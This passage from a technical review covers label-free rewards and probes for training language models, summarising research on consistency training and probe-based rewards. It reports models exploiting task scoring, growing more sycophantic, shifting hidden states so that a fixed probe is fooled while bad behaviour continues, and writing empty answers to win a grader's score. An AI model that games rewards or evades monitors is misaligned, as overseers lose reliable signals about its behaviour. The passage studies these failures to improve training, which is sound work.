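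Majority votes can still be a good reward for a while. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the errors in the reward share a component across a batch of problems. If wrong votes push the model in unrelated directions, they should largely cancel out. A habit of answering 0 is a shared error, so it wouldn't cancel. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes safeguards that intervene before a wrong majority becomes established, but notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Deciding when to stop training therefore requires a small set of problems with known correct answers.

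### Training for consistency can strengthen a fault

Agreement can also strengthen faults other than wrong answers. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on examples chosen to give them one of four faults, producing 108 faulty models. They then trained these models with seven methods that reward or enforce consistency and need no correct answers. For example, one method picks the most probable of three answers, and another keeps only answers that agree across different formats. The table shows how often each fault became less common.

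| Fault | Runs | Share in which the fault decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 175 | 63% |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training on bad advice | 160 | 72% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews | 173 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 25% |

(The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but these counts add up to 682. It seems to count 80 runs for two of the methods where its own results list 160.)

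Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Africa and Mani suggest that it got worse because it is a stable habit. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely. Training for consistency would then reinforce sycophancy and weaken the attempts to exploit the scoring.

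A control experiment supports part of this explanation. Sycophancy fell by 0.7 percentage points when the models trained on a single greedy answer to each prompt, with no selection, but rose by 7.8 points when they trained on answers they had revised themselves. The greedy training reduced the scoring exploits in 70% of runs, so simply training on the model's own output seems to account for much of the reduction in exploits.

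The effect also depended on earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in the base Llama models but hardly changed it in the versions already trained to follow instructions. All the faults were artificial, and language models did much of the grading, so the size of the effect in ordinary models is uncertain. It makes sense to deal with sycophancy before consistency training and to test for faults again afterward.

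### Heads as rewards

The best evidence that a head can be a useful reward comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-12B to detect false claims in long answers, using labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it, and other probes scored the retraction or correction. These scores were the main part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

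The full system reduced false claims by 58%. It flags claims, generates 32 possible responses to each and inserts the best one into the text. The trained model alone accounts for 10 of the 58 points, and the repaired claims account for 13. The other 35 come from the model making fewer false claims later in an answer after corrections are inserted. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't just become more cautious. Its scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU.

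Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using Gemini with web search. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the evaluation can miss mistakes the probes learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues did check labels by hand.

They also prevented the model from raising its reward by changing its own hidden states. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states that an unchanged copy of the original model computes for the text, so the model in training can raise its reward only by writing different text. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same design to train a model that writes practice problems.

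*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) shows what can happen without this precaution. In its experiments, models were trained to lower the score of a probe on their own hidden states, to reduce harmful or dishonest answers. When the probe's weights stayed fixed, the hidden states moved to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the bad behaviour continued. Refitting the probe after each update reduced harmful answers and improved honesty, and new probes could still detect both properties afterwards. The safer answers were sometimes odd, as when one model was asked how to make a bomb and gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

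Even when the score is read from an unchanged model, some text may earn a high score for the wrong reasons. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a model against a separate network that graded its reasoning. After about 30 iterations, the model began to write empty or very short responses, which the grader scored highly. Prasad and colleagues guard against this by multiplying the probe's score by ratings for clarity and relevance.

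Probes can also fail on tasks with many steps. In *PAIR*, Kim, In and colleagues (2026) tested probes on steps that followed a mistake. Some of these steps continued the mistake fluently and others corrected it. Probes on hidden states performed at or below chance in ranking the corrections above the continued mistakes, apparently because they measured how well a step fitted the preceding text. Using such a probe as a reward would discourage the model from correcting itself. Probes on attention did clearly better than chance in this test, but they were weaker when the earlier steps were right.

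If a head becomes part of the reward, the system needs a different check on its answers. Training changes the model in whatever way raises that head's score, so a high score afterwards is weaker evidence that an answer is right. The safest check is a set of graded answers that play no part in training.

### Choosing a method

When several of these situations apply at once, the one with the most expensive mistakes should decide the choice.

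| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Agreement among samples, or a cross-model probe if there are many questions | Both work from text alone, and the probe avoids generating extra answers |
| Few labels | Semantic entropy, or a head trained on entropy labels if sampling costs too much | Neither needs reference answers for training, which leaves the few labels for setting the threshold |
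| Long reasoning | Two chains, scored by agreement and stated confidence together | Each extra chain is expensive, and a hidden-state probe may favour steps that continue an earlier mistake |
| High volume | A cascade with a head first and samples for the middle band | The head takes milliseconds, and most answers need no samples |
| Shifting questions | Agreement among samples, with regular grading of displayed answers | A head can lose much of its accuracy on a new task, and the threshold may need to change for either method |
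| Costly confident errors | A head trained on accuracy labels, with a cross-model probe and a strict threshold | Agreement can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample |
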